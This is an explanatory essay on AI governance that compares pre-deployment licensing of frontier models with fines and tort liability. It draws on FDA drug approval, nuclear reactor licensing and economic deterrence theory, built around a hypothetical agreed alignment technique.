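# Pre-Deployment Licensing and After-the-Fact Enforcement of AI Safety Requirements

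## The two regimes and the question that separates them

Pre-deployment licensing and after-the-fact enforcement are two ways for a government to make companies follow a safety requirement. Under pre-deployment licensing, an AI developer may not release a model until a public authority has approved it. Stricter versions also require approval before the developer trains the model or uses it internally. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the developer needs no permission, but the authority punishes it if a violation comes to light. Many businesses are subject to both. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) gives the example of a restaurant, which may have to pass a safety inspection before it opens and can later face a penalty for failing to mark its exits clearly.

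In AI the argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. US bills often define them as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As of December 2026, the United States has no general license requirement for them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that sets up voluntary government access to models before release, states that it does not authorize one. California has had a penalty law in force since January 1, 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

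"Licensing" has a loose and a strict sense. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system in which developers register with a government body, which then requires certain practices during training and deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modeled on US Federal Aviation Administration aircraft certification, calls the strict version "approval regulation". Under its definition, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The strict sense is the useful one for comparing licensing with penalties, because it ties the decision to a particular model and requires the company that wants to sell the model to prove it is safe.

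A license requirement still needs a penalty behind it. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008), in *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law*, point out that somebody may disobey an injunction (a court order that forbids an act), so it needs a further sanction to back it. The same applies to a developer that releases a model without a license. Licensing does change what the authority has to detect. The release of a major model without approval is a public event, while only a few employees may know that a training run left out a safety method.

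### Technique T

Suppose researchers have found an alignment technique, T, which is a method for getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Experts agree that T works and that a frontier model without it is materially more dangerous. Using T delays a release by three months, which costs the developer $2 billion in profit, or about $22 million a day.

The developer may want to use T but leave it out because it fears that its rivals will not use it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this kind of contagion effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives to proceed carefully.

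No alignment technique has this standing today. When Smith argued for licensing in January 2024, even the science of evaluating models was "very much in its infancy". Testing has become more established since. By mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. But T stands for an agreed method for making a model safe, which a test of what the model can do does not provide.

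The question is worth asking now because regulators take a long time to prepare. Illinois enacted its law in the summer of 2026, but the independent audits it requires of large developers do not begin until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the interval as time to build auditing expertise and infrastructure. A legislature that began work on the day someone discovered T would face a similar wait, and a developer could release several models in the meantime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to wait anyway, warning that premature rules could ossify while the technology is still poorly understood. That warning is a stronger argument against writing today's methods into law than against working out which kind of regime could adopt a better method later.

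The example favors early intervention because it assumes that everyone agrees about T, which removes the most common reason for waiting. Shavell argues that the less the state knows about the danger of an act, compared with the people who commit it, the more attractive it becomes to wait and base sanctions on the harm that results. If nobody in government knows how dangerous an exposed live wire is, an injury at least provides evidence. When the state knows more than the private party, acting before harm occurs becomes more attractive. But the example doesn't assume that the state knows whether a particular developer has used T, and that uncertainty causes most of the trouble.

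### Penalties for violations and liability for harm

After-the-fact enforcement covers two kinds of rule. A violation-triggered penalty is a fine or an order for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. Harm-triggered liability is a duty to pay compensation that arises only after an injury. Shavell gives the example of a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety regulation requires. The authority can fine the hotel even if no fire has ever broken out. Under liability alone, the hotel would owe nothing until a guest was burned.

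This kind of liability falls under tort law, which lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes its two basic forms. Under strict liability the injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Frontier developers already face tort claims, even without an AI statute, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may well be liable even though it never released the model, but only once the worm has done damage.

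Liability can have an effect before then, because a developer can foresee a lawsuit, and the prospect may be enough to make it use T. But this works only if the developer has enough to lose. In Shavell's worked example, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is an expected net loss to society. The threat of damages will deter the person only if he has assets of at least 500, since a 10 percent chance of losing 500 balances the benefit of 50. If the state is instead certain to impose a sanction of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

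The same arithmetic works for T. In general, if skipping a precaution gains the developer *G* and leads to a successful damages claim with probability *p*, the threat of liability outweighs the gain only when the developer stands to lose more than *G*/*p*. Suppose that leaving T out carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster for which the developer would have to pay. With *G* at $2 billion, the damages must exceed $200 billion, and the developer must be able to pay them. A fine that is certain to follow the violation need only exceed $2 billion. (Certainty is doing a lot of work in that sentence, and the required fine rises as detection becomes less likely.)

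The gap widens for the largest harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort law gives a company no financial reason to avoid damage beyond what the company is worth, and that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they find such liability unfair. Fines avoid part of this problem because, as Van den Bergh and Visscher observe, a legislature can set a fine without regard to the loss the violation might cause.

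The two kinds of sanction also reinforce each other. If a statute required T, a developer that skipped it and then hurt someone would face the fine and also have a much weaker defense in court, because judges often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

### Where the law can act on a model

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement partly by when someone intervenes. His later book chapter lists the stages as before an act, after an act and after harm. For an AI model, it helps to divide the time before the act more finely, because a model can do damage well before its public release.

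| Point | What an authority or court can do | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Refuse permission for the training run | Licensing |
| Before internal use | Refuse permission to use the trained model inside the company | Licensing, if the law reaches that far |
| Before release | Refuse permission to offer the model to outsiders | Licensing |
| After a violation | Fine the developer or order it to comply | Violation-triggered penalty |
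| After harm | Make the developer pay compensation | Harm-triggered liability |

Most licensing in other industries applies to the sale or use of the product, and a release license for AI would follow that pattern. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives several reasons for requiring a license earlier. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use models internally and try them out with paid testers, so deployment has no sharp beginning. A company may also never release a model, and instead use it to develop intellectual property to sell. Approval at the development stage is less common but has precedents. In the United States, for example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

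A government can regulate both training and deployment. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need authorization before training. It would submit a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress and verification of its security measures. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Smith suggests a simpler arrangement, which requires a license only for deployment but grants it only if the developer shows that it trained the model safely. This would cover T even if developers can apply T only during training. But a refusal would come after the developer had spent its money on a model without T, and possibly after it had used that model for months.

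The table's phrase "after a violation" could mislead, because the timing of a violation depends on when the statute requires developers to act. If the law requires developers to apply T before any internal use, the violation occurs on the first day that staff use the model without T, and an inspector who finds out that week can intervene long before release. If the duty applies only to release, no violation occurs until the model is released. A penalty rule can therefore take effect earlier than a release license if the duty applies early enough, and only liability has to wait for an injury.

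### Three tests

Whether a regime would get T into the model depends on whether the rule can specify T and whether the authority can detect that T is missing and act before harm occurs.

Either regime can name T in its rules, since this is largely a matter of drafting. A design standard specifies the method developers must use, so it can require T by name. A performance standard specifies only the result, so a developer could skip T and argue that another method works as well. Either kind of standard can be a condition for a license or a rule enforced by fines. Tort law, by contrast, names nothing in advance. A court would decide afterwards whether leaving out T fell short of reasonable care. Courts give heavy weight to industry practice, so they would be much more likely to find that reasonable care required T if most developers had already adopted it than if none had.

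Detection is harder, because the developer knows whether it used T and outsiders mostly do not. A license applicant has to produce the evidence to get approval, whereas under a penalty rule the authority has to find it. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists powers the authority might need for this, including requests for information, site inspections and compulsory audits. A private plaintiff has an even harder task, because they must connect the developer's conduct to the model's behavior and that behavior to the injury. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved. Licensing looks best on this test, but only to the extent that the regulator can check the applicant's evidence. *Certified Safe* lists the creation of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its own proposal. If no experiment can distinguish a model with T from one without it, the regulator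 must rely mostly on the developer's records.

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, so it can prevent harm only by deterring developers. An authority can impose a penalty before harm occurs if it discovers the violation soon enough, but a fine alone does not add T to the model. If the developer pays the fine and continues without T, it keeps the three months it gained and the danger remains. To remove the danger, the authority must also be able to order the developer to apply T or stop using the model. A release license keeps an unapproved model from the public as long as the developer obeys it, but does not prevent harm from a model that the developer's own staff are already using.

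## How drug approval and reactor licensing make a safety measure compulsory

The United States has required approval for new drugs since 1938 and for commercial reactors since the 1950s. In both cases, the company must show that its product is safe before selling or operating it. At a few steps, however, the agency bears the burden of proof, and those steps matter most for a safety measure discovered late.

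### Drug approval

Before 1938, a US company could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. Then a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children. Congress responded with a law that barred a company from marketing a drug unless it had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with proof of safety, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). But if the FDA did not object in time, normally within 60 days, the company could start selling.

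Thalidomide nearly reached the US market through that gap. Companies in other countries sold it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It stayed off the US market because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress closed the gap by requiring the FDA's explicit approval, and it also required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

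The US applicant had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, and it had not needed the FDA's permission. A company (the "sponsor") now needs permission for human trials too, which it seeks by filing an investigational new drug application. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's own staff, the trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects, so at this first step it is up to the agency to find any problem.

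The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. It can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. A hold can also be partial, stopping one trial, or part of one, while others go ahead. Staff normally try to settle the matter with the sponsor before issuing a hold, but they can skip this if patients face immediate and serious risk. Once a hold is in place, the sponsor must answer every deficiency in the FDA's letter, and the FDA then has 30 days to reply. The trial can no longer go ahead by default if the agency misses its deadline; it may resume only when the agency tells the sponsor that it can.

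Trials usually run in three phases. The first tests the drug on a few dozen people, mainly to look for side effects and find a safe dose. The second tests it on up to several hundred patients with the disease, and the third on several hundred to several thousand. The FDA and the company agree on end points, the measurements used to judge success. Some end points are surrogates, such as a shrinking tumor, which can stand in for a remission that would take years to observe.

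The company then submits a new drug application, in which it must show that the drug is both safe and effective. For effectiveness, the 1962 law requires "substantial evidence", which it defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so doctors' testimonials aren't enough. The FDA has generally wanted two such investigations, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with confirmatory evidence. The law also requires the FDA to refuse a drug if there is too little information to determine whether it is safe, so the agency doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous.

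If the FDA won't approve the application as it stands, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. The company can fix them and resubmit, give up, or ask for a hearing, but it cannot sell the drug in the meantime. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's target for a decision is ten months after a 60-day filing period, or six months for a priority drug. (Those are targets for the review alone, after years of trials. The cost of such delay, and of wrong decisions, is a large subject of its own.)

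The FDA can attach conditions to an approval that are specific to one drug. The acne medicine isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so the FDA allows its sale only through a program that requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. The FDA can also require further studies after approval. In 2011, it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate end point, on condition that the company run another trial.

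That trial found no benefit, but removing a drug is much harder than refusing to approve one. To withdraw an approval, the FDA must present evidence against the drug and offer the company a hearing. The company then has to defend the drug, but it can usually keep selling it while the case continues. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020, and the agency withdrew it in April 2023. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can use a faster route, which requires finding an imminent hazard to public health.

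The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's influence to its control of market entry. A drug company can earn nothing from a new drug until the agency says yes, so it has a strong motive to do what the agency asks, whereas a rich technology firm can write regulatory fines into its budget. After a drug goes on sale, the institute finds, the agency's power drops sharply. This is an argument from the FDA's history and from a workshop of experts, with no measurement of compliance behind it. But the example of technique T points the same way. A developer that leaves out T to release sooner gains nothing if the authority will refuse the model, and it loses more sales with each day of refusal. Nor does the authority have to estimate the developer's profit in order to set a fine above it. (The institute itself thinks the drug model suits finished AI applications better than general-purpose models.)

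The FDA's demands also lead companies to produce new evidence. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the institute's project, has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The company pays for the trials and designs them around questions the agency has agreed to. If a license for a frontier model depended on showing that T had worked, developers would have a similar reason to invest in testing it.

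### Reactor licensing

A drug company can test its product on a few people before making much of it, but a utility can't test a full-size reactor before building it, so nuclear licensing has to begin with a design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the regulator must find that a plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before licensing it to operate. The regulator has long read this as requiring "reasonable assurance", as Judge Robinson explained in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), and the Supreme Court has accepted that reading. The applicant has to supply the evidence for the finding.

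Under the older procedure, the applicant needs two approvals. It first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, which may leave some technical questions open if the applicant has a plan for resolving them. It then applies for an operating license, based on the final design, when the plant is nearly finished. By then the owner has spent most of the money, so refusing the license is painful for everyone, including the regulator.

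Since 1989, applicants have been able to request a combined license instead, which covers both construction and operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settles the design before building starts. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses the owner must carry out and the result required for each. The owner may not load fuel until the commission finds that the plant has met all of these requirements. Disputes about whether the design is safe therefore take place while changing it is still cheap, and the only question left at the end is whether the owner built what it promised.

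Applicants design their plants to meet the commission's general design criteria, which are broad requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations. Criteria 35 to 37 cover emergency core cooling and its inspection and testing. The criteria apply to every water-cooled plant, and each license adds technical specifications for its own reactor, such as limits on power level and temperatures.

Once a plant has its license, the burden of justifying a new requirement shifts to the NRC. Under the "backfit" rule, which took its present form in the 1980s, the NRC may generally impose one only if it shows that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip the cost test if the change is necessary for adequate protection or if the plant does not meet existing rules. If an AI licensing law contained such a rule, an authority that learned of a technique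 like T after it had licensed a model would have to make a similar case before requiring it.

Reactor reviews have become faster. The NRC took almost four years, until February 2012, to grant a combined license for two reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia. It accepted TerraPower's application for a construction permit in Wyoming in May 2024 and finished the safety review about 18 months later. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the commission to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. It also set a timetable of about two years for combined licenses that use an approved design at an existing nuclear site. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 directed the commission to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors of any type and to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. The order uses caps on the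 commission's fees to enforce these limits, so the agency loses money if it is late. A missed deadline does not produce a license, whereas under the 1938 drug law an application could take effect if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

### Emergency core cooling

The history of the reactor's emergency cooling system shows how these procedures treat a known technique. A reactor's core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the used fuel is intensely radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. Otherwise the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, overheats. At high temperatures, the cladding's zirconium alloy reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the cladding shatters, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot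 get through, and then melt.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over its regulatory work in 1975, had long relied on the containment building to hold in radioactivity. By the fall of 1966, according to *Dilemma over Disasters*, a history of the agency's safety work, AEC experts recognized that a molten core might break through the building, so public safety depended on preventing the core from melting. The agency's outside expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pushed for action, and a task force confirmed the problem in 1967. Industry representatives complained about cost and delay. The AEC kept granting construction permits to plants whose emergency cooling was comparable to that of the latest designs, while some older plants already operating had "virtually no" such system.

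The regulator and its advisers made emergency cooling a requirement. In February 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote it into General Design Criterion 35, which demands a system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling". This is a design standard, but the word "abundant" left open how well the system had to work. By then the AEC had reason to question how well such systems worked. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho had tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had let the original water escape. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account sympathetic to the agency's critics, concedes that the model was unrealistic. The test mainly discredited the computer programs that had predicted a different result, but manufacturers used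 programs of that kind to show that the emergency systems in real plants would work.

The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971. A plant's owner had to show by calculation that, after the worst pipe break, the cladding would stay below 2,300 °F and no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The calculation had to assume that the water injected during the first rush of steam would be lost. Owners of newer plants had three months to submit an analysis, while owners of plants licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to improve their systems.

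*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* calls the criteria "remarkably convenient" for the industry, because every plant in operation or awaiting a license could satisfy them. *Dilemma over Disasters* reports that some plants would have to cut power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and 2 percent at two others. Both can be true, since a plant can meet a temperature limit by producing less heat. But a power cut of a few percent is a mild remedy if the system itself might fail, and *Dilemma over Disasters* concludes that the AEC acted so quickly for primarily political reasons. The agency had more than fifty plant applications under review, several regions were short of electricity, and it wanted something to reassure the boards that decided individual licenses.

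In December 1971, the three board members considering Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant north of New York City, announced that they did not yet have enough information to grant an operating license. Nobody had shown that the plant's cooling system would fail. But licensing was meant to put the burden of proof on the owner, and the board withheld the license because nobody had shown well enough that the system would work.

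The AEC responded by moving the question from the local boards to national hearings on the criteria, which opened in January 1972. That autumn, with the hearings still under way, it told the boards to disregard emergency cooling and go ahead with licensing seventeen plants. Opponents of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts challenged its license in court and lost. According to a summary by the law reporter ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974), the judges held that it would have been too speculative to weigh the costs and benefits of running the plant at reduced power under criteria that did not yet exist.

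The hearings revealed how much doubt there was inside the AEC. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two of its safety specialists, had warned before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licenses on it. G. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that prepared the criteria, testified that if one variable in the calculations were 20 percent lower, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Others testified that an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had stopped funding, named 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns.

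An applicant for a license must satisfy the authority, which decides what counts as enough. The AEC had never made applicants pay for the decisive experiments. Manufacturers told it in 1968 that their designs were "adequately safe without further major R&D", and it went on issuing permits while its own test program fell behind. Tests of emergency cooling in a working reactor, which the agency had scheduled for 1971, slipped to late 1974. The drug law, by contrast, instructs the regulator to refuse approval when information is insufficient. An AI licensing agency under similar commercial pressure could likewise accept a developer's calculations about T.

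### What happened to plants already running

The hearings led to stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* set out the staff's final position in April 1973. The commissioners essentially adopted the staff's proposals on December 28 and published them the following week. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, still contained the main limits in July 2026. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200 °F, and oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of its thickness. Hydrogen production may not exceed 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling system must keep removing heat for as long as the fuel requires.

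The rule therefore adds a performance standard to the design standard in Criterion 35, and it is just as specific about how a plant's owner must prove compliance. The owner cannot test the cooling system by breaking the largest pipe in a working plant, so it must calculate the outcome with an "evaluation model", a set of computer programs together with their assumptions and data. Originally, every model had to follow methods that the AEC prescribed in an appendix. Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988), an owner can instead use a more realistic model if it compares the model with experimental data and allows for the uncertainty in the result.

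The first round of proof took most of 1974. The manufacturer Westinghouse submitted its model in August, in seventeen volumes. It kept a complete listing of each computer program on its own premises, where only the AEC's reviewers could examine it. The reviewers rejected parts of the model and made Westinghouse remove them, including an extra criterion for predicting when the cladding would rupture, which they considered arbitrary, and a heat-transfer formula that did not suit the conditions.

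The owners of running plants had based their analyses on the rejected version, but the AEC let them keep running under tighter limits. Lear (1974), an official in the AEC's licensing office, sent one such order to the owner of the H. B. Robinson 2 plant in South Carolina on December 27, 1974. It found the plant's cooling analysis deficient and imposed additional operating limits at once. It also required a new analysis within six months or before any license amendment allowing the owner to reload fuel, whichever came first. The new limits were narrow. One lowered a bound on how unevenly the core could produce heat from 2.103 to 2.09, a change of less than 1 percent. In a decision for Three Mile Island 1, the AEC accepted the owner's proposed limits but still wanted a new analysis to verify them. The AEC could fit each order to one plant because each plant had its own license and calculations.

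Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to shut down twenty running plants, or cut their power, because nobody had established that their emergency cooling would work. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975. The court asked only whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful. Judge Robinson wrote that an agency could never consider stricter standards if hearing criticism of its existing ones obliged it to shut plants down. The Indian Point 2 board had withheld a license because of the same kind of doubt, but the court found that doubt insufficient to stop a plant already in operation.

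That difference makes it important to get a technique into the conditions before approval. Still, the owners of the running plants had to meet the new criteria. The South Carolina order suggests why, since the plant's license made it subject to all of the commission's rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect". The Code of Federal Regulations also keeps part of the burden of proof on the owner after licensing. An owner that discovers an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the analysis does not meet the rule, the NRC may restrict the plant's operation.

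A license for an AI model could contain the same clause. If researchers discovered T a year after the model's release, the authority could order the developer to apply T, or to limit what the model does until T was in place, without first proving that the model was dangerous. Without such a clause, or another law covering released models, T would be compulsory only for models licensed later.

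## How the threat of a penalty changes what a developer does

Under after-the-fact enforcement, whether a developer uses T depends on what it expects to lose by leaving T out. The usual way to work this out comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by doing something else. The theory covers tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as burglary. It probably fits companies better than burglars, since a company's gains and losses are mostly financial.

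### The deterrence condition

Suppose that breaking a rule brings a developer a gain *G*, that the authority detects and punishes the violation with probability *p*, and that the fine is *F*. The developer's expected utility from the violation is

*p* × *U*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*G*),

where *U* is the value it places on each outcome. A developer that cares only about the average amount of money (economists call this being risk-neutral) can simply compare *G* with *p* × *F*. The violation does not pay when

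*p* × *F* > *G*.

Leaving out T gains the developer $2 billion. To deter this, the fine must exceed $4 billion if the chance of getting caught is one in two, and $20 billion if it is one in ten. The arithmetic is the same as for liability, where *p* was the chance of a successful damages claim. Here *p* is the chance of detection, which an authority can raise by inspecting more thoroughly. If inspections raised it to four in five, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

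The *p* in the formula is the developer's own estimate, so inspections it doesn't know about or doesn't take seriously have no effect. Delay also raises the $4 billion, to about $6.4 billion if a case takes five years and the developer discounts future money by 10 percent a year.

Becker pointed out that detection costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Halving the probability of being caught, *p*, and doubling the fine, *F*, deters a risk-neutral offender just as well. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. One practical obstacle is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe.

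The offender's assets set a harder limit on what fines can deter. If a developer has only $3 billion to lose and a one-in-two chance of being caught, its expected loss cannot exceed $1.5 billion, so no fine will deter it from taking the $2 billion. Raising the chance of detection above two in three would deter it. People with experience of the courts often told economists that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's theory this holds only if offenders like risk, but a company already facing bankruptcy has a simpler reason to ignore a larger fine, which is that it could not pay it.

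### Shavell's four determinants

Becker's condition applies to any sanction, whether it follows the violation or the harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide which it should follow: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. "Regulation" here means any safety rule that applies before harm occurs, including both license conditions and rules backed by fines.

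Private parties usually know the most about everyday risks. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a backyard. No authority could know the odds that the tree will hit the neighbor's garage, so the law leaves the risk to liability. Regulation works better when the necessary knowledge is easy to get, such as how to pasteurize milk, or so technical that an expert agency understands it better than the people it regulates.

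A frontier developer knows far more than any agency about how it trained its model. But experts are assumed to agree on T, as they do on pasteurization, so an agency does not need the developer's private knowledge to decide that T should be in place. Liability also leaves the decision about T to the developer, whose judgment may be biased. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release models are the ones that judge their own models safest, however irrationally.

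The ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and T cuts its probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. T then prevents $9 billion of expected damage, well over its $2 billion cost. But a developer with $100 billion to lose reduces its own expected damages by only $900 million, so under liability alone it will leave T out. It would need more than about $222 billion at stake for T to save it money, and that figure would be the same if the catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage.

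A company's market value overstates what it could pay, because a disaster would cut that value just when victims needed the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) assesses which developers could have survived a sudden $20 billion liability, given their finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have, OpenAI and Anthropic might have if investors had put in more money, and smaller startups probably could not have. Those finances have since changed, but startups still own many assets, such as algorithms and brands, that are hard to turn into cash in a bankruptcy, and their staff can leave.

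The prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage precautions. If an accident would bankrupt a company anyway, the money it spent on precautions is money its victims would otherwise have collected, which makes precautions cheaper for the company. As Trout notes, this matters little when the probability of harm is low, so it does not help much with catastrophes.

Even a rich developer can disregard damages if nobody is likely to sue. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source. The harm may also take years to appear, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some harms, such as election interference, are hard to express as the injuries and property damage that courts deal with. If a criminal used the model to do the damage, a court may also decide that the developer could not have foreseen it, and some courts have shielded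 gun makers even from misuse the makers could foresee. In the example above, a 50% chance of a lawsuit would double the assets needed for deterrence, to about $444 billion.

Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts have nothing to do until someone is hurt. If everyone took enough care to prevent all harm, liability would cost nothing to run, while a regulator would still have to check everyone. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that this saving should let courts examine behavior in more detail than regulators do. But the saving is small for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and checking each of them should cost little compared with the $2 billion at stake in T.

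So three of the four determinants favor a rule that applies before harm, at least for a technique that everyone agrees on. They don't show whether the rule should take the form of a license or a fine.

### Using regulation and liability together

Shavell's formal model shows when a legislature should use both. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the chance of an accident, *a*(*x*). If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *a*(*x*) × *h*. Under liability, a party with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing a lawsuit instead minimizes

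*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The developer therefore takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets. It still responds to its own level of risk as long as the harm is smaller than its assets.

Regulation has the opposite weakness. The regulator knows how *h* varies across the whole group but not what it is for any one party, so it sets a single standard that suits the average. This is too strict for the safer parties and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. (Shavell assumes that nobody may carry on the activity without meeting the standard, which amounts to a license, but says in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way.)

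When both apply, each party takes whichever level of care is higher: what the standard requires or what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile. In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator acting alone would require $86.12 of spending on care. The best standard changes once liability is added:

| Assets of each party | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard when used with liability |
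|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

With the strongest liability, in the top row, the standard affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and everyone else spends more than it requires. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that nobody spends more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

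For a catastrophe, a frontier developer belongs in the bottom row or below it, so a legislature should make a rule about T as strict as it would be without liability. But the same developer also causes smaller harms that it can easily pay for, such as damage from faulty code, and liability for those harms can push it to do more than the rules require. This is a reason not to shield a developer from lawsuits merely because it has a license or follows the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a shield would reduce the incentive to go beyond the required practices and could stop those practices from improving.

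Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the risk, the standard should be higher, and if they underestimate it by enough, regulation alone is best. An agency with classified intelligence about attempts to misuse AI models might have such knowledge.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under uncertainty, for example when a company cannot tell how much care a court will demand, negligence liability alone leads to the wrong amount of care. A safety standard can correct this, and again it should be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper of the same title, found that the argument needs one more premise, which they call mild. For T, a statute that named the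 technique would remove much of the uncertainty about what a court would expect.

### The case for waiting until harm occurs

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability is a better tool for AI than either detailed rules or approval. He points out that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Before a legislature can require an expensive precaution, or an agency can refuse a model, somebody has to settle how much risk is acceptable. Liability does not require that decision, because what the developer pays depends on the harm that occurs. A developer that believes its model is harmless can release it, but must pay for any harm the model causes.

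The developer is in the best position to find precautions, and liability also gives it a reason to keep looking for them for as long as the model is in use. Under a rule, it has little reason to do more than the rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency.

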